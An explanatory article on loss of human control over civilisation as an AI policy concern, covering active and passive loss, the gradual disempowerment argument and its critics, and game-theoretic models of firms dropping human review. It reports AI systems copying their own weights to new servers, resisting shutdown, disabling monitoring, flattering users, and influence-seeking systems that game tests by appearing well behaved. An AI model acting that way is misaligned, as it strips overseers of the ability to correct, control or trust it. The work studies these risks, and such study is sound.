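# Loss of human control over civilisation as a concern in AI policy: arguments, evidence and proposed rules

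## What losing control over civilisation means

Loss of control over civilisation would mean that people could no longer collectively steer their economy, governments and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions. The concern is mostly about general-purpose AI, which can write, program, plan and operate other software instead of doing one narrow job. The second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that governments set up in 2023, records that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

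The phrase "loss of control" covers at least three situations. In the first, a single AI system may escape its operator, so that the company running it tries to correct it or shut it down and fails. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model had the opportunity to copy what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, and did so.

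Many AI systems may also be collectively outside anyone's control, even though each has an operator. For example, trading programs and purchasing agents from different firms could act on one another's outputs, spreading a fault that no single firm caused through all of them. Some researchers worry about collusion between agents and about correlated failures, in which similarly built systems fail in the same way. The origin of such a failure can be hard to trace.

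People may also lose control by handing decisions to AI systems one at a time until they no longer direct society, even though each system's operator still controls it.

Writers on the subject often do not say which of these they mean. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus that a policymaker could act on. Terms from aviation, defence and nuclear power did not provide a workable definition either. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards.

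### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is most usefully divided into active and passive forms, according to what the AI does. In active loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control because they undermine or evade human direction by concealing their actions, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people lose control by relying on AI for decisions and other important social functions, even though no system disobeys anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as reasons for this reliance.

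According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control can happen only if AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, have a propensity to use them that way, and are deployed where they can do harm. Passive loss of control requires only deployment, because a society can come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody can overrule it, even if the system is incapable of deception and has no goals of its own.

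*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only active loss of control through power-seeking systems. Its reason is that a system which resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This compares two kinds of misbehaving AI system but does not address passive loss of control, where the resistance comes from voters who like the service, firms that would lose business, and staff who have forgotten how to do the work.

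How quickly control is lost is a separate question from how it is lost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys how the term is used, distinguishes an overt, quick takeover from an accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point. An evasive system could quietly gather access for years, while a society that has delegated decisions for decades could discover in one afternoon that it has lost control, when it first tries to reverse a decision.

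The survey also describes passive loss a little differently from the *International AI Safety Report*. In the survey, people stop exercising meaningful oversight over AI systems, whereas in the report, heavy reliance on AI undermines human control more generally. The difference matters because people could supervise each AI system well and still lose control of the society those systems run, if nobody supervises their combined effect.

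### A city that keeps every formal power

In a hypothetical city, the council starts using an AI system for budget forecasts in year one. By year three the system drafts the whole budget and councillors amend a few dozen lines. In year five another system starts ranking applicants for city jobs, and in year seven the police adopt one that sets patrol schedules street by street. By year ten the council passes the budget as drafted, the personnel office hires from the top of the list, and the sergeants who used to write the schedules have retired. The city charter has not changed. The council can still reject any budget, change any hiring rule and order any patrol, and all the systems do what the city told them to do.

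The systems obey their instructions, but the council may still not be in control. The city asked separately for a balanced budget, recruits who stay and fewer reported burglaries, but it never instructed any system to keep the council able to change course. Each instruction also names something easier to measure than what residents want. Burglary reports, for example, fall when streets become safer, but also when victims stop calling the police.

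*Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches the same course for a whole society. Early adopters of AI do well, which pushes their competitors to follow. Later, a company's share price plummets after its board goes against its AI's advice, and officials realise they do not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Signs of drift appear only after that, as the systems advance measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people. The sketch draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), which set out the slow version of the risk in full.

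This council's formal powers never changed, so they can't show whether it has lost control. The number of amendments it makes is also weak evidence. A council that passes every budget unchanged may be unable to do otherwise, or it may be satisfied, like someone with a good accountant who signs the tax return without redoing the sums.

A better test starts from a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, 2026) says that even extensive discussions of the subject fail to establish what control is, and ties control to the "setting and getting of goals". The council can test whether it still gets its goals by voting for a change that the system would not have proposed, such as moving a fifth of night patrols to the outer districts. It can then watch whether the patrols move, how long that takes and what else goes wrong. If nobody can write a schedule without the system, or the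 next automatic update cancels the change, the council is no longer getting the goals it sets.

It is harder to establish whether the council still sets its own goals. Councillors might get everything they vote for and still decide little themselves, because the system drew up the options and supplied forecasts that nobody at the council can produce or check.

How hard it is to reverse the change also matters. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term loss of control for cases where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If the council could return to handwritten schedules within a month by paying for some overtime, it has only delegated a task. If returning would take four years of retraining while burglaries rose and lenders charged the city more, the charter would still let the council reverse its decision, but no council facing an election would do so. The definition does not say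 where between these two cases delegation becomes loss of control.

Elections can provide evidence of whether voters still control a city's government, without a staged trial. The political theorist Langdon Winner proposed in 1977, in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* (2018), asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" and looking for conditions that prevail whoever ostensibly holds power. If the opposition wins the city election but the budget, hiring and patrols hardly change, that would suggest that votes no longer influence them. This finding needs a baseline, because debt payments and pension promises fix much of any city's budget, and a new council may have changed little in year zero too. The telling evidence would be a decline in the effect of elections over the ten years.

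The same caution applies to the whole example, because councils relied on permanent officials and outside consultants long before AI. Chin accepts this and concludes that the potential for loss of control, defined this way, has existed for a long time and does not require superintelligence. This could be a reason for calm, since cities have lived with partial control for generations, but it could equally mean that AI makes an existing weakness worse. When a city loses control, the national government can send in administrators and residents can move away, whereas a civilisation would have no outside help.

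Some people would not mind the outcome. 80,000 Hours accepts that certain versions of "disempowerment" could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems, and that humanity might one day choose to cede the future to them. Its profile also lists the objection that advanced AI would help people deal with these problems if other dangers are avoided. 80,000 Hours is worried about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. The city's residents might therefore be safer and richer in year ten and still have lost something, depending partly on whether they would have agreed to the exchange if asked.

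A takeover by people differs from a loss of human control. Suppose that the mayor's circle quietly instructs the hiring system to favour loyalists and the patrol system to neglect opposition districts. Residents have lost their say, but the mayor's circle still controls the systems, and a court or a later election could in principle remove it from power. The case therefore doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control. Kulveit and colleagues make the same distinction between power that AI concentrates in a small group of humans and power that passes to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. The two can overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that less human control is desirable. That person might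 lose control of the system too.

### The idea from 1863 to 2023

The fear of gradually losing control to machines is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name "Cellarius", wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* proposed, half in jest, that machines were evolving and that people were breeding their own successors. Butler described this happening without a revolt, writing that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". He thought people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them, though he allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without help.

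Butler then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. But that would show only that people depended on machines. Dependence makes passive loss of control possible but does not amount to it. A modern city could not give up its sewers, for example, but they do not govern it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how people could lose control of machines they had built. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine must remain subject to its maker because nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. Checkers programs that learned from play could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours. Machines also act faster than people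 can follow, so human criticism may come far too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that follows its program to maximise productivity, and whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener compared the danger to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, the council in year ten has every power to act but too little information to act on. Wiener also saw trouble in slow processes, because each person taking part sees only a limited stretch of them. Ten years would span several councils, and each would judge only the small step in front of it. Wiener's article covers active loss more briefly. He observes that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must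 often have dominated a duller Roman master.

Winner (1977) turned from single machines to whole societies. He used the title of his book, *Autonomous Technology*, as a label for all claims that technology has slipped out of human control, and asked how much truth they held. His best example is military. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise under a plan that moved two million men by rail, on a timetable that fixed even the number of train axles crossing a given bridge. Later that day word came that Britain might keep France neutral, and the Kaiser ordered the advance in the west to stop. Although he held supreme command, he knew only how to start the mobilisation, and his chief of staff replied that the advance could not be stopped.

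Yet the historian Barbara Tuchman, on whose account Winner relied, pointed to evidence that the plan could have been halted. If so, the Kaiser lacked the knowledge and honest advice he needed to stop it. This fits a complaint by the critic Seymour Melman, which Winner reports. Melman argued that men may be captives "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons distracts from the officials who make the decisions. Winner granted that his own approach was one-sided.

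Winner also addressed a more general objection from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that organisations do well without an overview if they change policy in small steps and adjust to one another. On that view, the city council need not understand the whole. Winner answered that small adjustments can add up to harm as readily as to benefit, and that once things go wrong in a system nobody understands, "one scarcely knows where to begin". His answer shows that incremental change does not guarantee safety, but not that harm is likely.

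In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) included gradual loss among the threats to humanity's whole future, which he sorted into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" leave people alive but permanently stuck. A "shriek" is a future that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One of his examples is a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values. A "whimper" is a civilisation that evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

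Competition drives Bostrom's main "whimper" scenario. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be quick, and any that spent resources on worthwhile but unproductive "hobbies" would fall behind those that did not. The hobbyists might die out unless property rights were nearly perfect, and even then their share of total resources would shrink. Bostrom saw one possible way to avoid this, by deliberately shaping the selection pressures, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists. That requires coordination, because a society that protects its hobbyists loses ground to one that does not. He called this reasoning a suggestive narrative, not a proof, and it concerns posthuman civilisations more than present institutions. The scenario also describes a loss of value, which is not the same as a loss of control. But it could happen without anyone disobeying anyone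 else, and Bostrom warned that the process could be hard or impossible to stop once it had begun.

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and raised the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Governments took up the subject that November, when world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit declaration listed problems of control, along with misuse and cybersecurity, among the risks of the most advanced systems. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. In the 2026 edition, the section on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote refers readers interested in the passive kind to a section on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios.

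## The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that incremental AI progress erodes human influence over society until people can no longer recover it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued for it in *Position*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They had posted a longer version online that January. *Position* is a position paper with no new data, so its conclusion depends on its reasoning.

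AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system would not be enough to prevent this kind of passive loss of control.

### The six claims

As Kulveit and colleagues present it, the argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well.
2. Several things keep them that way, including voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
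3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could pull the systems further from human interests.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

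Political scientists and economists can already study whether institutions serve people, and why. But nobody can yet observe a national economy or government that runs mostly on AI, so claims about what would happen in one are predictions. These predictions also depend on AI becoming able to do most human work better or more cheaply than people can.

The claim that institutions serve people is modest. Governments wage wars and firms pollute, but over time people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Some evidence suggests that voters contribute less to this than one might hope. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared US government decisions on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002 with what different groups wanted. Most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with the affluent or with organised interest groups. This finding counts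 against the idea that American government serves its citizens well, but it could make the rest of the argument more worrying. If votes steer policy only weakly, Americans' living standards must depend more on something else, possibly the country's need for their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why institutions serve people. Explicit alignment occurs when people deliberately steer institutions, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need human labour and cooperation to run. A general who cares nothing for soldiers still has to feed them, and a factory owner with no interest in education still wants workers who can read. AI would weaken implicit alignment directly by making the soldiers and workers unnecessary.

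### The economy, culture and the state

Firms need people as workers and customers. Wages give most households money to spend, and what they buy influences what firms produce. If AI takes over most jobs, including management and investment, wages shrink and household spending has less effect on production.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people receive 90% of an economy's income and the other 10% goes to AI-run companies that reinvest everything they earn. Human income grows by 3% a year and the companies' income by 10%. After 60 years people are almost six times as rich, but their share of total income has fallen to about 15% and most of the economy produces things for companies.

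In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. In the same example, this could happen even while human incomes are rising. If the companies bid up the price of land and energy by 7% a year, a household that spent 10% of its income on them at first would need 98% to buy the same amounts 60 years later.

The example assumes that the companies' income never reaches people, and critics dispute this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, points out that people own companies and would by default own the AI systems too. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition among cheap copies could push their pay down to running costs. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes accept that most people might own very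 little, but on this view the economic argument leads to extreme inequality among humans, with some humans still holding the wealth.

One of the paper's authors replied that it is hard to keep a constant share of an economy whose leading companies keep changing. Another gave the example that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. But, as a critic answered, the same rules would bar most AI systems from investing, so they explain why some people would fall behind others better than why people would fall behind AI.

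Culture depends on people because they create it, pass it on and choose what to read, watch and believe. To survive, a culture has also had to keep its members alive and working. A movement that persuaded all its followers to stop eating, for example, would not last long. AI could remove this limit, because AI systems could keep spreading an idea after it had ruined the people who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical of much of the argument but finds this point persuasive.

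Relative disempowerment in culture might be quite pleasant. People would have more films, news and companionship than ever, most of it made by AI to suit their individual tastes, but they would have less influence over which values spread. Under absolute disempowerment, people might adopt beliefs that lead them to give up their freedom or even their lives.

One objection is that people would still decide what to consume. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well. One of the paper's authors argues that this objection treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already influence what very rich people believe.

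Another critic doubted that producing most of the content would be enough. Suppose groups favouring human control fund 1% of AI-made content and their opponents fund 99%. People could still prefer the 1% if the smaller budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be. Whether the opponents win depends on how much more engaging the extra money makes their content.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. These people can refuse to cooperate, which gives rulers a reason to treat them tolerably even without elections. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, as some states are funded by oil revenue, would depend less on its citizens. If AI systems also did the work of officials, police and soldiers, rulers would lose most of their other practical reasons to listen to citizens.

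In the relative case, citizens keep their services and their votes, while AI systems draft, interpret and carry out laws that few people understand. In the absolute case, the state no longer needs its citizens, so it might deny them food or basic liberties. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a reasonable view if AI is more competent and better motivated than people, and compares human control to letting a 10-year-old make big decisions. On this view, not handing control to reliably aligned AI systems could even be a grave mistake.

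Losing relative power is not always a disaster. In a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change few people now regret. He asked whether a peaceful decline in human power could also be good from an impartial ethical perspective. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, who shared most of their basic needs and lived under the same laws. Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on what the AI systems would value and whether their welfare matters morally.

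### When one safeguard has to replace another

People who lose influence in one part of society can often use another part to defend themselves. Workers whose wages fall can vote for higher taxes on their employers, and citizens with a bad government can support a free press. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence in the economy, culture or the state could instead weaken their influence in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. More favourable laws would then increase their profits, which they would use to gain more influence.

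Fixing a problem in one part of society could also make people depend more on another. One of the paper's authors argued, in reply to critics, that more would depend on the state if people lived on investments or redistributed taxes instead of wages. Suppose AI removes most wages, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Household budgets recover, but people who used to be paid by many different employers now rely on one government. That government no longer needs their taxes and may not need their labour either, so it has less reason to keep them secure.

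The critical notes raise the question of why this would be new, since governments already enforce all property rights and could in principle take anyone's savings today. The reply was that wages limit the damage. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will recover, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing else. This shows why people would be more exposed if a government turned against them, but not that it would do so. Voters who all depended on the same payment would also have a strong reason to defend it.

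The same critic also asked why three systems that now serve people fairly well should not keep one another healthy. Links between systems can spread improvements as well as damage. A prosperous public can pay for good journalism, for example, which exposes bad officials. So the fifth claim, that drift spreads, gives no reason to expect decline unless something first pushes the systems away from human interests. In the paper, AI does this by removing the need for people and outcompeting them. If those claims about AI are wrong, the links could protect people instead.

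### Whether formal control would survive

Losing implicit alignment would not automatically remove explicit control. Most retired people do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and often receive generous pensions. But a government that mistreated them would anger younger people, whose work it needs and who expect to retire one day. If nobody's work were needed, no group would have this protection.

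Explicit control may also depend, less visibly, on people's cooperation. An election result takes effect because officials, police and soldiers carry it out, and many of them might refuse to serve a government that ignored it. If their jobs were automated, people could still vote, but this possibility of refusal would be gone. Elections would then depend more on whoever commands the automated police. Voting would be more fragile but not meaningless, since that person could still obey the result.

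*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that unless AI systems are misaligned, the people who formally control the state and the leading AI companies would keep their power, which points towards rule by a few people. Only a few countries lead in AI, and dozens of people control the main governments and companies. The author asks why these people would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. He or she can imagine all humans losing power even after researchers have solved alignment but, after a couple of days with the paper under discussion, guesses that this is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

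One of the paper's authors replied that presidents and chief executives often serve the organisations they appear to run, and that people can keep formal authority after losing real authority. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it.

However, British kings did not lose their power quietly. As another commenter noted, Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, a later revolution removed James II, and their successors gave up powers knowing what had happened to kings who resisted. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but not that people can lose power quietly when they know they are losing it and have the means to resist.

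The two sides also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would obey. One author saw two possibilities. The systems could serve the state in general, in which case officials would approve decisions that nobody had really made. Or they could serve one person, such as a president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship and provoke resistance. The notes question why a system serving the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. As a middle course, AI systems could follow the division of authority that constitutions already set among parliaments, courts and ministers. But someone would have to design them that way, and keep doing so while each office pressed for more control.

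Part of the dispute comes from what each side means by alignment. The author who replied defined it as doing what the developer wants and approves of, and resolving conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad, and thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI met this standard. The notes' author thinks the danger from such AI would be much smaller than the danger from AI that seeks power. Both agree that a much stronger kind of alignment, in which AI carries out what humanity would want on careful reflection, would prevent the problem.

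The argument is stronger as a case that most people would lose influence than that everyone would. Rule by a few people does not count as humans losing control to AI, but the two outcomes might differ little for someone without shares in an AI company.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

If AI systems reliably tell the truth, people should find out that they are losing influence while they can still act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this to national leaders and the heads of AI companies. They could ask an extremely capable assistant whether their decisions were leading to catastrophe, and agree to hold back if they were. Because there would be few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to cooperate now in exchange for cooperation later. In the worst case, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates competed, and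 control the delegates' resources afterwards.

Another critic thought that powerful people might not even need an agreement. Company directors who learned that a new structure would end their power could vote against it out of self-interest. People could also use their own AI systems to copy any strategy that gained influence for others. On this view, competition might waste resources, but it would not by itself transfer them from people to machines.

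One of the paper's authors called this a good objection and accepted that the paper had not directly addressed it. This author thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to cooperate. People may be fine if cooperation is easy, but if it is hard, they could see the danger and still fail to avoid it.

An AI adviser might also serve someone other than its user. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI systems, and they decide what those systems may help with. One of the authors imagined a citizen whose assistant confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. The assistant then refuses to help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, so the citizen is little better off for knowing the truth.

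People may not want the truth either. The notes include the strongest case for gradual disempowerment that their author could write, as a test of the author's own doubts. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, several regions of the world build their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt it for particular customers. Customers like systems that flatter them and give them an edge over others. They come to hold beliefs that justify giving AI more freedom, such as that it's fine for AI to use resources for its own purposes, even worthless ones, or that events 20 years away do not matter. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but their rivals' customers treat those systems' warnings as attacks on their status. A cautious minority keeps investing and holds some power for a while, though its share shrinks. The author found this case "more convincing than I expected",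 but still thought other AI dangers more likely.

Enough decision-makers also have to act on a warning. Suppose AI advisers recommend a treaty to stop governments from removing human oversight. If only half the governments follow the advice, the race continues. Climate change is partly comparable, because governments have done less than scientists recommend despite decades of scientific agreement about the danger. But leaders might respond faster to a threat to their own power than to one that falls mainly on other people or later generations.

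Competition might prevent even leaders who believe the warning from acting on it. The paper argues, and some models of competition assume, that an organisation that waits hours for people to discuss a decision could lose to one whose AI systems decide in seconds. A critic asked why the slower group should disappear when it could survive with a smaller share. The answer depends on whether small losses build up until people have almost nothing or stop at some level.

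In the hypothetical city from the previous section, an adviser could warn the council in year three that nobody will be able to write a patrol schedule by year ten. Keeping a few sergeants in practice would cost little at that point, but acting on the same warning in year ten would cost far more. Advisers would therefore help most early on, when the harm is still easy to dismiss. Truthful AI would weaken the idea that people could lose control without noticing, but it would do less to weaken the idea that they would notice and carry on.

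### Losing influence and losing it permanently

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible", meaning that a way back might exist in theory but not in practice. This claim needs its own evidence, because people may still be able to stop a feedback loop that speeds up the loss. People have regained lost influence before, as when countries recovered from dictatorships or companies brought outsourced work back in-house.

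Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. They describe three steps in which AI systems first receive authority over important decisions, people's real ability to shape events then erodes, and finally the realistic ways of restoring it disappear. Delegation shows only that the first step has happened, because people may still have the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each later step needs its own evidence.

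On this definition, people could be permanently disempowered while living long and prosperous lives. A population that had lost its income, by contrast, might still be able to recover through a general election. Whether disempowerment is relative or absolute therefore does not determine how long it lasts.

Sienicki and Sienicki use simple notation to show why a worsening trend doesn't settle the matter either. They write *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) for what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) for society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap between the two is

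*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

If AI capabilities grow faster than the ability to control them, *G* increases. But *G* could grow and still leave a comfortable margin of safety, or stay constant at a level that is already dangerous. There is no common unit for measuring capabilities and control, so the formula helps organise the question but cannot give a numerical answer. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat recovery separately from *G*, so even years of rising *G* would not show whether people could still regain control.

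Lost skills are one possible obstacle to recovery. If nobody remembers how to run a power grid or write a budget, people cannot quickly take the work back. This alone would probably not make the loss of control permanent, because people could learn again, perhaps with AI teachers, if they had time and permission. The delay could be harmful if hospitals and food supplies depended on the systems people wanted to replace.

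Laws could create a more lasting obstacle. If AI systems could own property, they might accumulate wealth that no human owner could reclaim. One of the paper's authors expects the present lack of legal rights for AI to be the most important existing protection, and the first to weaken. A parliament could later repeal AI property rights, but the wealth AI systems had built by then might influence the parliament.

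Automated force seems the hardest obstacle to remove. Governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. If machines replaced soldiers and followed orders or laws the public could no longer change, protest and strikes would lose much of their power. Yet someone would usually have written those orders, and if a small group of people still controlled the machines, the result would be a lasting dictatorship.

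*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process would help people to recover. In a sudden takeover, people might understand the danger only when it was too late to respond. A gradual loss of control would give them time to study the problem as it appeared, with help from powerful AI. If everyone were losing badly, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop the process. The piece concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

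That conclusion depends on people becoming better able to respond as the problem becomes clearer, or at least not losing that ability too quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect the reverse, because the same process would weaken the elections, public debate and bargaining power that people would need. AI could make people both better informed about the problem and less able to do anything about it. It is hard to justify postponing preparations that are easy now but would be difficult later, such as keeping some staff trained to work without AI.

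Another objection in the notes is that AI might not remain slightly misaligned for long enough for gradual disempowerment to happen. Millions of AI systems might spend years working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Reasonably well-aligned systems could make their successors better aligned, and the problem might shrink. If the systems were badly misaligned, some might sabotage the work, and the main danger would be an active takeover. Gradual disempowerment would then depend on an intermediate level of misalignment that might not last. But according to the notes, customers and companies might not choose the best-aligned systems even if researchers knew how to build them.

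### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Control could also be lost slowly in a different way from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse. Manipulation might damage public trust while insecure software exposes essential services and economic disruption makes people poorer. Society might withstand each problem alone, but after years of them, a shock it would once have survived, such as a large attack on power grids, could bring down several systems at once.

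Both hypotheses involve harms that build up and reinforce one another, and neither needs an AI system that tries to seize power. In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, institutions become too weak to survive a shock. In gradual disempowerment, no trigger or collapse is necessary, and institutions could become richer and more efficient while people gradually lose influence over them.

The two concerns therefore require different evidence. Slower recovery from cyberattacks, bank failures or blackouts would support Kasirzadeh's. A society could recover from all of these as quickly as ever and still be moving towards gradual disempowerment if votes and household spending had less and less effect on what its institutions did.

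Some measures would help with one problem and worsen the other. An AI-run electricity network that repairs itself within seconds makes a cascading blackout less likely, but it also makes people more dependent on AI if engineers stop learning to run the network themselves. Keeping trained crews and manual controls would help with both problems, because the crews could restore power after a collapse and take over if the public no longer wanted AI to run the network.

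## What theoretical models say about competition and automation

Competitive erosion is the loss of human decision-making that results when firms or states that keep people in charge fall behind rivals that do not. Kulveit and colleagues use the idea to explain why people would hand over decisions they might prefer to keep.

AI researchers have described, mostly through verbal arguments and stories, how competition could push people out of decision-making. Economists have used equations to work out how automation would affect wages, but the firms in their models don't choose how much human oversight to keep.

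### Two firms that could drop human review

Suppose two rival lenders use AI to decide on loan applications. Each can have staff review the AI's decisions or let them take effect immediately. The table gives one lender's yearly profit, in invented units.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops review | 14 | 6 |

If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 6 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. The firm earns more by dropping review in both cases, so both firms drop it and each earns 6, although each would earn 10 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if both managers understand the AI perfectly and would rather keep their staff.

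A regulator could change the result by fining any firm that drops review. A firm gains 4 by dropping review if its rival keeps it, and 2 if its rival also drops it. If the fine is certain to be imposed, it must therefore exceed 4 to make keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 3, one firm would keep review and the other would drop it and pay the fine.

If inspectors catch only a quarter of breaches, a firm that cares about its average profit will treat the fine as a quarter of its size. To deter a breach, the fine must then exceed 16, which is more than either firm earns in its best year. A firm without savings might therefore go bankrupt before paying in full. Ramakrishnan discusses this limit in a law article on negligence and strict liability, under the heading of incentives for care "in the Shadow of Insolvency".

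The firms might also restrain each other without a regulator, because they compete year after year. Each could keep review for as long as the other does, and drop it for good after a breach. A breach would raise a firm's profit by 4 once and lower it by 4 in every later year, so restraint pays if the firm values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. But each firm has to be able to tell whether the other still reviews its loans, which is hard because a reviewer who approves everything looks much like one who checks each loan properly.

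Now suppose that the public bears the cost of bad decisions, so each firm earns 12 when both drop review. In the original example, an enforceable agreement to keep review would raise each firm's profit from 6 to 10, so both firms had a reason to ask for one. Here the same agreement would cut each firm's profit from 12 to 10, so they have no reason to agree on restraint and some reason to lobby against it. Together, the firms gain 4 by dropping review. If the public loses more than that, its loss outweighs their gain, but it has no part in their decision.

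Timing also matters more in this version. A fine of 5 that was certain to be imposed would stop either firm from dropping review first. It would not bring review back after both had dropped it, because a firm that returned to review alone would earn 4, compared with 7 if it kept paying the fine. Restoring review would require a fine above 8, or above 32 if inspectors caught a quarter of breaches.

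The example assumes that dropping review is profitable. Christiano, Critch and Russell, and Hendrycks each give reasons why it might be.

### How competition could remove people from decisions

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A developer can train an AI system by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the developer can soon see whether it worked. The developer has no similar test of whether the system helped Bob work out whom he should vote for. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies, so it improves results on measurable goals much faster than on goals that are hard to measure. The hypothetical city is a small example, because burglary reports there can fall without any fall in burglary.

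People would notice when some measures failed and choose better ones. Christiano expects choosing measures to become too hard for human reasoning, so that people hand the work to AI systems that also learn from measurable results. States that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. People would get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. This loss of control is passive because every system pursues the goal people gave it.

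The second half of the post concerns active loss. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own purposes would score well because good performance would win it more trust and work. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope is that developers change systems gradually, and might arrive at roughly the right goals before a system is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. If influence-seeking systems spread, tests for good behaviour could reward those that were best at appearing well behaved. Automated forces might eventually ignore orders from military leaders.

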